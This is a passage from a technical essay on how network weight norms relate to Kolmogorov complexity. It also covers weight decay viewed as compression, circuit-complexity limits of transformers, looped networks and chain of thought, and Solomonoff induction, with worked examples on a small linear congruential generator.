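The network also has to read the matrix. It keeps two lists of b numbers, one with a 1 at the current column and the other with a 1 at the current row, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrix by the column list picks out the current column. The network then adds δ in the current row, subtracts δ in every row, and replaces negative results with 0. In the current row, an entry of δ gives δ + δ − δ = δ, and an entry of 0 gives 0 + δ − δ = 0. In every other row, the result is 0 or −δ, and −δ becomes 0. Adding up all the rows therefore gives δ if the current entry is non-zero and 0 if it is not.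 After each reading, the network updates the lists to mark the next entry, so reading the whole matrix takes b² repetitions of the layer.

The reader needs a number of weights proportional to b, which limits how large the matrix should be. In a larger matrix, each non-zero entry has more possible positions and so carries more bits, but the counters are longer. Musat sets b to about n/(log₂ n)², so the reader's share of the weights tends to zero as n grows, while each entry still carries almost log₂ n bits.

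The reader outputs b² zeros and ones, which the network writes into the sequence, one per position. A fixed Turing machine then recovers the program from their arrangement and runs it on the input. The same transformer layer can simulate any Turing machine, using one position for each tape cell. One number marks the head's position, and others hold the machine's state. Attention brings in the state from neighbouring cells. For every combination of state and symbol, four hidden units compute what to write, whether the head arrives from the left or right, and whether to emit a symbol or halt. Each repetition of the layer carries out one step of the machine. The head moves at most one cell per step, and each repetition adds a cell, so the tape never runs out.

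The simulator's weights depend on the universal machine and not on the program, so they count as a constant, but they still account for most of the weights when the program is short. For a 400-bit program, such as the one that prints the small generator's values, K/log₂ K is only 46. Even a Turing machine with five states and five symbols needs 100 hidden units in this construction. A small enough network would do better with the sixteen-entry table.

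For the generator with modulus 2³¹, minimising the norm would instead favour the rule over the table. A table network of the same kind would need more than two billion non-zero weights, one for each value, while a looped network can store the one-line formula and a machine that evaluates it with far fewer. The network that stores the rule might look odd on inspection, because its weights hold a program's code in compressed form, which the network unpacks in its first steps.

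### A million-bit program

The theorem describes the limit as programs grow longer. We can use Musat's formulas to check how far a realistic program, such as one of n = 1,000,000 bits (125 kilobytes), is from that limit.

Log₂ n is 19.93, and its square is 397.3. Dividing a million by 397.3 and rounding up gives b = 2,518, so the matrix has b² = 6,340,324 places. The construction sets the number of non-zero entries to

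k = n / log₂(b²/n) = 1,000,000 / log₂ 6.34 = 1,000,000 / 2.665,

which is about 375,300. The limiting formula n/log₂ n gives 50,172. The matrix alone thus has about seven and a half times as many non-zero weights as the limit suggests, and the reader adds up to 27,708 more.

The gap closes slowly because each entry is credited with about log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n bits. The second term is tiny compared with the first when n is astronomically large, but for a million bits the two terms are 19.9 and 17.3.

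| Program length (bits) | Limiting formula | Non-zero entries in the matrix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 50,172 | 375,300 | 7.5 |
| 10⁹ | 33 million | 97 million | 2.9 |
| 10¹² | 25 billion | 54 billion | 2.1 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 3.0 × 10⁹⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁹⁷ | 1.1 |

The formulas don't work for short programs. At 100,000 bits, they require about 251,000 non-zero entries in a matrix that has only 131,769 entries in total. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that n is sufficiently large.

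Part of the excess at a million bits comes from a convenient but loose estimate in the proof. With 375,300 entries, the matrix could store about two million bits. About 146,000 non-zero entries in a matrix of the same size would be enough for a million bits. That is still almost three times the number given by the limiting formula, without counting the reader and the simulator. The true minimum may be even lower, since nobody has shown that this is the best layout for a program of that size.

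The theorem is reliable as a statement about how weight norm grows with program length. A program a thousand times longer needs several hundred times as much weight norm, however the network is arranged. The theorem is much less useful for converting a particular network's norm into a number of bits.

### Weight decay as compression

With the model's length measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the total that the MDL rule minimises is

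C(f) = −log₂ P(data | f) + K(f),

where P(data | f) is the probability that f gives to the data. Training with a penalty on the weights minimises a similar sum,

L(f) = −log₂ P(data | f) + λ N(f),

if it finds the best weights for every function. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since N(f) is about K(f)/log₂ K(f), multiplying it by log₂ K(f) would recover K(f). But λ has to be a single number that applies to all candidate functions, and each candidate has its own K.

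Musat shows that a single value of λ works well enough. Let B be the smallest possible C(f), the length of the best two-part description of the data, and set λ to about log₂ B. If B is a million bits, λ is 19.93. By the limiting formula, the penalty for a candidate with K = 500,000 is then 500,000 × 19.93/18.93, or about 526,000, which is 5% too high. The penalty for a candidate with K = 1,000 is 2,000, twice what it should be, but an error of 1,000 bits hardly matters in a total of a million. Because the logarithm changes slowly, the penalty is off by a large percentage only when K is much smaller than B, and the error is then small compared with B.

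The function with the lowest penalised loss therefore gives a total description length whose ratio to B tends to 1 as the tasks become more complex. Setting λ requires an estimate of B, which nobody can compute, but only the logarithm of the estimate has to be accurate. If B is a million, an estimate of two million changes λ by 5%.

The result doesn't guarantee that this function is the one the best short description would use. A ratio close to 1 can still mean a large difference in bits. If B is a billion, a description that is 0.1% too long is a million bits too long, which leaves room for a different program or for many wrong predictions. The proof also requires the complexity of the best function to grow without limit. The small generator fails this condition because its rule stays the same length however many values it produces.

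The largest gap between this result and ordinary training is that L(f) refers to the best possible weights in the best possible architecture. Musat proves nothing about whether training finds them. No algorithm can compute N(f) for every f, because such an algorithm would also approximate K to within a logarithmic factor, which is impossible.

Weight decay as practised also differs from the penalty in the theorem. The original form of weight decay adds the sum of squared weights to the loss. AdamW, a widely used training method for language models, instead shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, separately from the adjustment that reduces the error. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if AdamW converges when every step uses all the data, it converges to a candidate solution of a different problem, minimising the loss while keeping every weight below 1/λ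 in size. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) finds a similar constraint for the newer method Muon, but on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch its input.

A cap on the largest weight doesn't limit the number of non-zero weights. With λ = 0.1, the cap is 10, so a network with one weight of 1 and a network with a billion weights of 1 both satisfy it, although the theorem's total T is a billion times larger for the second. The theorem therefore can't be applied directly to networks trained with AdamW, even if training reached the best solution under the cap. The May version also left open how spectral norms relate to K, noting that these norms control how sensitive a network is to its input, not how much information it contains.

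Experiments at least support the idea that the strength of the penalty has to fit the task. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the best setting for predicting unseen text was 0.5 for Llama-2 models with half a billion and one billion weights, and 1.0 for one with four billion, compared with the usual default of 0.1. These models were trained on 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight. When a one-billion-weight model was trained on 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 was better than 0.3 or 1.0. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text and found that the best setting was 30 times larger than standard practice.

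This pattern is compatible with the compression result. The theorem sums the loss over all the data, while ordinary training averages it, so comparing them requires dividing λ by the amount of data. Because λ grows only logarithmically, the penalty added to the average loss should weaken as the data grow. But the same is true of any penalty based on a fixed preference among models, so the experiments are weak evidence for a link with K in particular.

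Experiments on small networks provide evidence against treating any norm as a stand-in for description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes tests that started from networks already known to solve a task perfectly, such as recognising correctly nested brackets. Training with a penalty on absolute or squared weights increased the test loss in every case. The perfect networks were not local minima of the penalised loss, so a small change to the weights could lower it. A penalty on the network's description length tended to preserve or simplify the perfect network.

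These tests don't contradict the theorem, because Musat's weights can change only in steps of δ and the equivalence with K appears only for very complex functions. In an ordinary network, the weights can shrink by any amount, and a slightly worse fit may be worth the smaller penalty. But the tests do suggest that the theorem is of little use for predicting which small network a norm penalty will select.

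### Random weights and the universal prior

Solomonoff induction uses the universal prior, a distribution over programs that favours short ones by halving a program's probability with each additional bit of length. A distribution over network weights can similarly favour small norms. Since small norms correspond to short programs, one might expect weights drawn from such a distribution to produce something like the universal prior.

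The May version's abstract claimed a match of this kind. The proof gave each network with W non-zero weights a prior weight of 2⁻ᵂ and summed these prior weights over all networks that print a given string. According to the proof, this sum agrees with Solomonoff's prior up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The proof bounded the number of networks with W non-zero weights by W raised to a multiple of W, multiplied that bound by 2⁻ᵂ, and treated the sum over W as a geometric series dominated by its first term.

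That step fails because the terms grow. Even if the number of networks is only Wᵂ, at W = 100 it is 10²⁰⁰, while 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰. The product is 10¹⁷⁰, and the next terms are larger still. The November version states that a prior that shrinks by a constant factor for each unit of N(f) can't add up to 1, whatever the factor, because the number of functions grows faster than their prior weight falls. The weight-decay result could absorb the logarithm into λ, but here the logarithm makes the step fail because a prior has to cover programs of all lengths at once.

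Musat then considers a different way of generating random networks, drawing each weight independently from the same distribution. The distribution may change as the network grows wider. The result depends on the average number of non-zero weights.

If the average number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm approaches zero. When the average is a million, for example, the chance of drawing fewer than 500,000 non-zero weights is at most 4 in a million. If the average stays finite, almost no network emits a symbol or halts, because doing either requires some number in the network's internal list to have both a non-zero weight leading into it and a non-zero weight leading out to the output. With 1,000 non-zero weights scattered at random among a billion places, the chance that any number has both is at most 0.2%. The universal prior, by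 contrast, gives each short program that does something useful a fixed share of the total probability.

Musat says this negative result is only partial. A network with many idle units can have a huge norm and still compute a simple function, so the first kind of distribution might produce a reasonable prior over functions even though it almost never produces a small norm. The result might also differ if the network size were chosen at random. Earlier work found that random weights favour simple functions in networks without loops, and the November version does not contradict this.

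### Networks without loops

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proved a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers. These networks have a fixed number of layers, no loops, and real-valued weights. Jacot uses circuit size instead of program length. Circuit size is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function on binary inputs. A circuit can only approximate a real-valued function, so its size depends on the permitted error ε. For many functions, the size grows like ε⁻ᵞ for some rate γ. With γ = 3, halving the error takes eight times as many gates.

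The simplest version of Jacot's norm, R, multiplies the absolute value of each weight by how strongly the output responds to that weight, then adds up the results. A large weight that hardly affects the output contributes little. One can then delete connections at random, keeping the important ones with higher probability and enlarging the survivors to compensate. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 connections, even if the network started with a billion. A network with few connections converts easily into a small circuit. This argument is a heuristic, and the full proof uses a more complicated norm that also limits how much errors can grow through the layers.

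To turn a circuit into a network, the construction represents false as −1 and true as 1. The minimum of two numbers then acts as AND, the maximum as OR, and a change of sign as NOT. A few neurons can compute each of these operations. The rest of the construction extends the circuit's outputs smoothly to inputs between the binary ones.

The two translations give a looser guarantee than Musat's, because going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. Minimising the norm therefore guarantees only a circuit of at most the square of the optimal size, apart from smaller factors. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, the guarantee allows a million. Jacot suspects that this squaring happens only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps. The gap is smaller for a chain of smooth functions. If each function has ten inputs and two derivatives,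 the guaranteed γ is 6.5, against an optimum of 5. The norm also depends on smoothness, not just circuit size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a very small circuit, but a continuous network can't reproduce the jump exactly.

In exchange, Jacot's setting offers a possible route to a result about training. When γ is greater than 2, the difficulty of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their difficulties. The set of functions below a given difficulty is then nearly convex, which means that mixtures of easy functions are still fairly easy. Convexity often makes it possible to find the best solution through small improvements, without getting stuck. From published measurements of how language models improve with more data, Jacot estimates their γ at about 18, well above 2. But the convexity applies to functions, while training adjusts weights, and no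 one has yet proved that gradient training finds small circuits.

A function with a small circuit has fairly low Kolmogorov complexity. There are at most (3T²)ᵀ circuits with T gates, since each gate has one of three types and at most two inputs. A circuit of 1,000 gates therefore takes no more than about 21,500 bits to describe. The smallest circuit can in principle be computed by trying all circuits in order of size, since every circuit finishes, but this search would be far too slow for large circuits.

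The converse fails because a short program can run for a very long time. A loop lets a program use the same instructions a billion times, while a circuit that follows it step by step needs a new set of gates for each step. The small generator has a shortcut. Applying its rule twice turns x into 5 × (5x + 3) + 3 = 25x + 18, which equals 9x + 2 modulo 16. We can combine any number of steps this way into one multiplication and one addition, so even the billionth value needs only a small circuit. For many other programs, nobody knows a shortcut like this.

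## What depth, precision and running time rule out

Designers of cryptographic hash functions try to prevent such shortcuts. SHA-256, one of the most common, scrambles its input in 64 rounds, each of which needs the previous round's result, and returns 256 bits. A few hundred bytes of code can take any 256-bit input and apply SHA-256 a billion times, feeding each result back in. The Kolmogorov complexity of this repeated function is therefore at most a few thousand bits, and an ordinary computer can compute its output in minutes.

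A network without loops performs a fixed number of steps for every output. Consider a program that applies SHA-256 a billion times. Each application takes roughly 100,000 logic gates, so a network that copied the program step by step would need about 10¹⁴ gates, arranged in 64 billion successive rounds. Nobody has found a small network of fixed depth that gives the same outputs, or proved that none exists.

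This is a problem only if the network has to handle every input. For a single starting value, it can store the 256-bit result and do no hashing.

### Time-bounded complexity and logical depth

The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, and Kᵗ(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f within t steps on every input. Kᵗ(x) never increases as t grows, and it eventually reaches K(x). Unlike K(x), Kᵗ(x) is computable, because one can run every program up to roughly the length of x for at most t steps and take the shortest one that prints x. For long strings, there are far too many programs to do this in practice.

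If one pass through a network takes t steps, the earlier upper bound on K(f) also holds for Kᵗ(f):

Kᵗ(f) ≤ |interpreter| + |weights| + a small overhead.

The weights of a network without loops therefore need at least about Kᵗ(f) bits, which can be far more than K(f). If the time limit t allows only a million hashes, the obvious program for the billion-fold hash is too slow, and the known alternative is a table with 2²⁵⁶ rows.

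Even Kᵗ overstates what a network can represent, because it counts steps without accounting for which of them have to wait for others. A wide network may perform a trillion multiplications in one pass, but only a few hundred in succession. A fixed-depth network is limited by both the size of its weights and the number of successive steps.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures the calculation that went into an object. In a simple version of the definition, the depth of x with an allowance of s bits is the fewest steps in which any program of at most K(x) + s bits prints x. A record of coin tosses is shallow, since the shortest program more or less contains the record and prints it at once. A string of a million ones is shallow too. A list of the hash chain's values, recorded after every billion steps until there are a million entries, is probably deep. The list is 256 million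 bits long and its program takes a few thousand bits, but running the program means computing 10¹⁵ hashes, which takes about three years at ten million a second.

A network could still store the whole record of a long calculation in its weights and return any entry in one pass. Logical depth only limits how those weights could have been produced. Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. If a network quickly produces deep outputs from shallow inputs, its weights must already be deep, and someone must have done the long calculation during training or before it.

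### One pass through a transformer

Researchers usually use circuits to study the limits of transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that circuits fit because a transformer does a fixed number of parallel operations on lists of numbers, whereas older classifications of languages assume a machine that works through symbols one at a time. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All of them except NOT can have any number of inputs. The smaller class AC⁰ is defined in the same way, but its circuits have no majority gates.

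*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the basic limit, which Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023. A TC⁰ circuit can compute any single pass of a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and numerical precision proportional to log n bits.

The precision has to grow because attention counts by averaging. Suppose an attention step averages zeros and ones over 1,000 positions. With 500 ones the average is 0.500, and with 501 it is 0.501. 8-bit numbers between 0 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so they can't distinguish the two averages, but 10-bit numbers can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that, given enough blank positions to use as workspace, fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰ if precision is constant, and exactly those in TC⁰ if it grows. Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ can't compute parity, so no fixed-depth transformer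 with constant precision can compute the parity of arbitrarily long inputs in one pass.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as any fixed power of n. It also proves that a transformer stays in TC⁰ if it writes only about log n intermediate symbols before answering. With two possible symbols and 3 log₂ n steps, for example, there are only n³ possible sequences, so a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written.

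A long-running program may still fit into a shallow network if its steps can be combined, as the small generator's can. Modulo 16, four steps give x + 4 and eight give x + 8, so thirteen steps (8 + 4 + 1) give 5x + 15. Starting from 7, this gives 50, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 16, the same result as applying the rule thirteen times. The generator with modulus 2³¹ needs 31 stored jumps of this kind, and a network can combine them in pairs over five rounds.

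It seems to be harder to decide, from a list of a graph's links, whether a path joins two particular points. *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats the fact that transformers of fixed depth and reasonable size are in TC⁰ as evidence that they can't do this in one pass. The evidence depends on the conjecture that circuits whose depth grows like log n can solve problems that constant-depth circuits can't. According to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), most experts believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

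The lower bounds proved so far are weak even for very shallow circuits. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, show that a function needs nearly n²·⁵ gates in a circuit with two layers of weighted threshold gates, which is much like a two-layer network. This improved on a decade-old record, and the function comes from a class that allows exponential running time. Widely used conjectures can also turn out false. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time.

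All of these results concern growth with n. They don't rule out a hundred-layer transformer that handles every graph up to some size.

### Loops and intermediate steps

A network can solve the graph problem by applying the same layers repeatedly. It starts with a table of which pairs of points are directly linked. In each round, it adds a pair if the table already links both points to some third point. Each round doubles the maximum path length that the table covers, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 points. The table for 1,000 points has a million entries, so the network also needs blank positions to store it.

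*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that, with a polynomial number of blank positions and about (log n)ᵈ repetitions, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, which are those solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows like (log n)ᵈ. Together, the classes for all d make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. The theorem's assumptions, as restated in *Looped Transformers* (2026), include precision that grows with n and an idealised attention step that averages equally over the best-matching positions. With blank positions but no additional repetitions, transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰.

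Language models more often gain depth by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each symbol the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the calculation can continue. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an early proof in which every written symbol records one step of a Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

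With the same number of steps, a loop can do more than a chain of thought because it updates every position at once, while the chain adds one symbol per step. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) proves this for (log n)ᵏ steps, assuming TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹. But a chain of thought can run for a polynomial number of steps, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* notes that under standard conjectures this makes it stronger than a loop limited to (log n)ᵏ steps. The number of steps matters for the billion-fold hash because nobody knows how to compute the hashes in parallel. A model that wrote out every intermediate result would produce 64 billion hexadecimal digits.

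The memory required is much smaller. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of weights at fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window, the stretch of text it can attend to, is long enough. The proof uses a machine that keeps its memory in a queue, reading symbols at the front and adding new ones at the back, much as old text leaves a sliding window and new text enters. The window length matches the machine's memory up to a constant factor and doesn't depend on the number of steps. For the hash chain, the window needs room only for the current hash and some intermediate calculations.

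A single set of weights can run any program, since the weights can simulate a universal machine and the prompt can contain the program. The weights then act as an interpreter, and the information about the particular program is in the prompt, so we can't infer from this kind of universality how many programs the weights themselves hold.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do some simple arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. This doesn't contradict the universality result, because this paper's proof keeps one transformer fixed for inputs of every length, while the universality proof lets the window grow with the task.

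Other constructions let the precision grow, but very slowly. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the attention weights need a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. For a trillion steps, log₂ log₂ is about 5.3. If the model regularly replaces its working with a summary, the precision depends on the memory used instead of the number of steps. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat's looped networks have fixed-precision weights, but their intermediate values can be arbitrary fractions.

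### Weights with endless digits

If weights can be real numbers with infinitely many digits, a network can do things that no computer can. In *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) studied recurrent networks, in which a fixed set of units repeatedly update their values from one another. Each unit computes a weighted sum and clips it to between 0 and 1.

Such a network can read a weight one bit at a time. Write the weight in base 4, with the digit 1 for every 0 bit and the digit 3 for every 1 bit. The bits 1, 0, 1 become

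3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

To read the first bit, a unit multiplies 55/64 by 4 and subtracts 2, which gives 1.4375, and clipping turns this into 1. The network then multiplies 55/64 by 4 and subtracts the digit 3, leaving 7/16. Reading again gives 4 × 7/16 − 2 = −0.25, which is clipped to 0. The clipped result is always exactly 0 or 1 because the digits 0 and 2 never occur.

Suppose bit i of a weight is 1 if program number i halts and 0 if it runs forever. A network with this weight can determine whether program i halts by reading the first i bits, although no Turing machine can solve this problem in general. The weight already contains the answers, but no program can print them all, so nobody could compute the weight or write it down.

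Finite running time limits how much of a weight the network can use. In T steps, only the first c × T bits of each weight affect the result, for some constant c that depends on the network. Balcázar and colleagues measure the information in those bits with a form of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. A weight's complexity is the number of bits r(n) from which a program can produce the weight's first n bits in polynomial time. The program is also given n, which doesn't count toward r(n).

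r(n) provably plays the same role as advice, an extra string that a Turing machine receives along with its input and that depends only on the input's length. The table shows what networks can decide in polynomial time.

| Weights | Problems decided in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Integers | Those that need only a fixed, finite memory |
| Fractions | P, the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |
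| Real numbers with r(n) proportional to log n | P/log, which is P with that much advice |
| Any real numbers | P/poly, which is P with polynomially long advice |

There are infinitely many levels between the last two rows. For instance, raising r(n) from multiples of log n to multiples of (log n)² makes new problems solvable. To prove this, Balcázar and colleagues take an incompressible sequence of bits and define a problem whose answers spell out longer and longer pieces of it. A network with richer weights can store enough of the sequence to solve the problem. If a network with simpler weights could also solve it, those weights would give a shorter description of the sequence than an incompressible sequence can have.

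The definition of r(n) needs a time limit because a short program may be able to print a weight's digits, but only after exponential time. By plain K, such a weight contains almost no information beyond the number of digits required. But a network that already has the weight can read off the results without repeating the calculation, which lets it solve some problems outside P. With computable weights, polynomial-time networks decide exactly the computable problems in P/poly. A Turing machine could eventually compute anything these networks compute, but the networks can be much faster because the time spent preparing their weights isn't counted.

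An ordinary computer stores each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so real networks can't reach the levels above P. Their weights can still hold precomputed results, but only as many as fit.

### How much data a shorter program could save

The difference between programs and circuits also affects learning. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares an ideal learner that describes functions as Turing machines with one that describes them as circuits. Both see examples of a function that takes n bits and returns one, and both choose the shortest description that fits every example, which is the minimum description length (MDL) rule without corrections. The results for circuits also hold for plain finite-precision networks that never reuse a weight, because a function's descriptions as a circuit and as such a network have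 the same length up to a constant factor.

To reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, such a learner needs no more than

(a/ε) × (log(1/δ) + |f| + b)

examples, where |f| is the length of the shortest description of the function and a and b are constants. A shorter description therefore lowers the number of examples that guarantees success. Pinon and colleagues define the gain as the number of examples the circuit learner needs divided by the number the Turing-machine learner needs.

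Under this guarantee, circuits can have at most a constant advantage over Turing machines, since a Turing machine can contain a circuit interpreter. Turing machines can have a much larger advantage over circuits if running time is unlimited. One short program goes through all truth tables for n-bit inputs until it finds one that no small circuit comes close to computing, and then answers from that table. The program has the same length for every n, so a learner that uses programs needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with n, while a learner that uses circuits needs a number that grows at least like 2ⁿ/n. But for n = 20 there are 2^1,048,576 truth tables, so the function has little to do with any data people could collect.

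For programs with a polynomial limit on running time, Pinon and colleagues use parity as their example. One short program computes it for inputs of any length. If the circuit learner sees far fewer than n examples, it can fit them with a circuit of fewer than n gates, which ignores at least one input bit. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the circuit's answer, so the circuit is right on exactly half of all inputs. The Turing-machine learner's gain over the circuit learner is therefore almost proportional to n. The gain appears only once n is large compared with the length of the parity program, because the Turing-machine learner also needs examples to learn that program.

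The gain that the guarantee can establish also has an upper bound. A circuit can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with about t log t gates, so if the machine must finish within nᶜ steps, the gain is at most about nᶜ(log n)². For a limit of n² steps, this leaves a wide gap between n and n²(log n)².

Closing the gap would settle open problems. Using the guarantee to prove that the gain can grow like n¹·¹, or any power above 1, would prove that some problem in P needs circuits larger than n¹⁺ᵗ for some t above 0. Proving that the gain never grows that fast would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson listed P ≠ NP as unproved on November 24, 2026, and put the chance that it is true at 96%. Pinon and colleagues also show that the faster growth follows if some function computable in exponential time needs circuits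 of exponential size.

When they wrote, the best lower bounds on general circuits for problems of this kind were only proportional to n. An OpenAI paper about matrix multiplication changed that in November 2026. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed the paper contained a larger bound for deciding whether all items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) proved the step to ordinary circuits in the proof checker Lean. For a list that takes n bits to write, the circuit needs at least about n(log n)ʰ gates for some h above 0. Any power of log n is eventually smaller than any positive power of n, so this first superlinear bound is still too small to decide how fast the gain can grow.

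The case against neural networks is weakest for networks that reuse their weights, which Pinon and colleagues leave out. A recurrent network can compute parity by keeping one bit of memory and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. Its weights, like a program for parity, are the same whether the input has ten bits or ten million.

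## What an ideal learner would recover

A network may be able to represent a program and still not learn it, either because there is too little data or because training can't find it. A learner with unlimited computing time would face only the first obstacle, so imagining one shows what can be learned from the data alone.

Even this learner has to prefer some explanations to others. Suppose it has seen the outputs 7, 6, 1 of the small generator and knows only that each of the sixteen values determines the next. There are 16¹⁴ tables in which 6 follows 7 and 1 follows 6, and each possible value comes after 1 in 16¹³ of them. If the learner treats all tables alike, it can't predict the fourth output better than chance. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this for functions of any finite size. They add that a learner can't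 acquire this preference from experience alone, because finding out which preferences work is a learning problem of the same form.

Restricting the learner to a small family of candidate functions doesn't help by itself. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. The function x fits these values, and so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19, but the first maps 0 to 0 and the second maps 0 to 9. Varying the last two coefficients of either formula gives a family of 361 functions, so a rule that favours small families can't choose between them. However, x is shorter to write, and Solomonoff induction turns that difference into a rule for prediction.

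### A weighted vote of all programs

Solomonoff induction gives every program p on the reference machine a starting share of 2⁻|p|, so a 400-bit program gets 2¹⁰⁰ times the share of a 500-bit one. The programs may print forever. The probability that the data begin with the string x is

P(x) = the sum of 2⁻|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next symbol is *a* is then P(xa)/P(x), as *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out. A program stops contributing to the prediction as soon as it prints a symbol that differs from the data, and the relative weights of the remaining programs stay the same.

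To derive the error bound, let q be the shortest program that prints the whole endless sequence. This program is never ruled out, so P(x) is at least 2⁻|q| however long x gets. In the code described earlier, a symbol to which the learner gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so x takes −log₂ P(x) bits in total, which is at most |q|.

The same argument works when the generating program is random. Suppose it gives the string x probability μ(x), and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes these probabilities. If the vote is over programs that compute probabilities, the generating program starts with a share of 2⁻ᴷ⁽μ⁾, so P(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ⁽μ⁾ × μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

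−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

Even someone who knew the true probabilities would have an error of −log₂ μ(x) bits, and the learner's total error exceeds that by at most K(μ) bits. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the two kinds of vote give the same P up to a constant factor, which changes the bound by a constant number of bits.

For the generator with modulus 2³¹, each value in a plain list takes 31 bits. If a 600-bit program prints the sequence, the ideal learner's total log loss is at most 600 bits, about the length of a list of 19 values. The learner can give the right next value a probability of 1/2 or less at most 600 times, even if the sequence runs forever. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar result for squared error, whose expected total is at most proportional to K(μ) however long the learner predicts.

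A program's length affects the bound only through its starting share. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that, on every sequence, a weighted vote over any list of predictors loses at most −log₂ w bits more than a predictor in the list with starting share w. If a million-line program had a share of 1/2, the vote would lose at most one bit more than that program. But the shares can't add up to more than 1, so only a few programs can have large ones. Solomonoff gives the large shares to short programs, and which programs are short depends on the choice of language, which is still disputed.

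No computable predictor can do this well on every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the original argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a simple version. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigned a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at every step. The sequence is still computable, because a program can run the predictor and choose each bit by this rule.

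Every trained network is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly. But the program that prints this sequence contains the network, so the sequence may be as complex as the whole weight file. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a large network predicting well on sequences with much shorter programs.

### Solving for the small generator

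Outside knowledge can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose it knows that the small generator has the form

next = (a × current + c) mod 16,

but not the numbers a and c. There are 256 possible pairs. The step from 7 to 6 requires 7a + c to equal 6 modulo 16, which leaves sixteen pairs, one for each a. The step from 6 to 1 requires 6a + c to equal 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 5. Then c = 6 − 35 = −29, which is 3 modulo 16. The three outputs 7, 6, 1 have fixed the whole rule.

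The subtraction determines the multiplier because 7 and 6 differ by 1. If the learner had instead seen two separate steps, from 7 to 6 and from 15 to 14, subtracting would give 8a = 8 modulo 16. Every odd multiplier satisfies this equation, so eight rules would remain.

If the modulus is also unknown, every modulus from 8 upwards has a rule that produces the outputs 7, 6, 1. The rule (5 × current + 1) mod 10, for example, gives 7, 6, 1 and then 6. The fourth output of the real generator is 8, which leaves only the moduli 16 and 32. Both give 11 as the fifth output. The sixth output is 10, whereas modulus 32 would give 26, so six outputs are enough to identify the modulus as 16.

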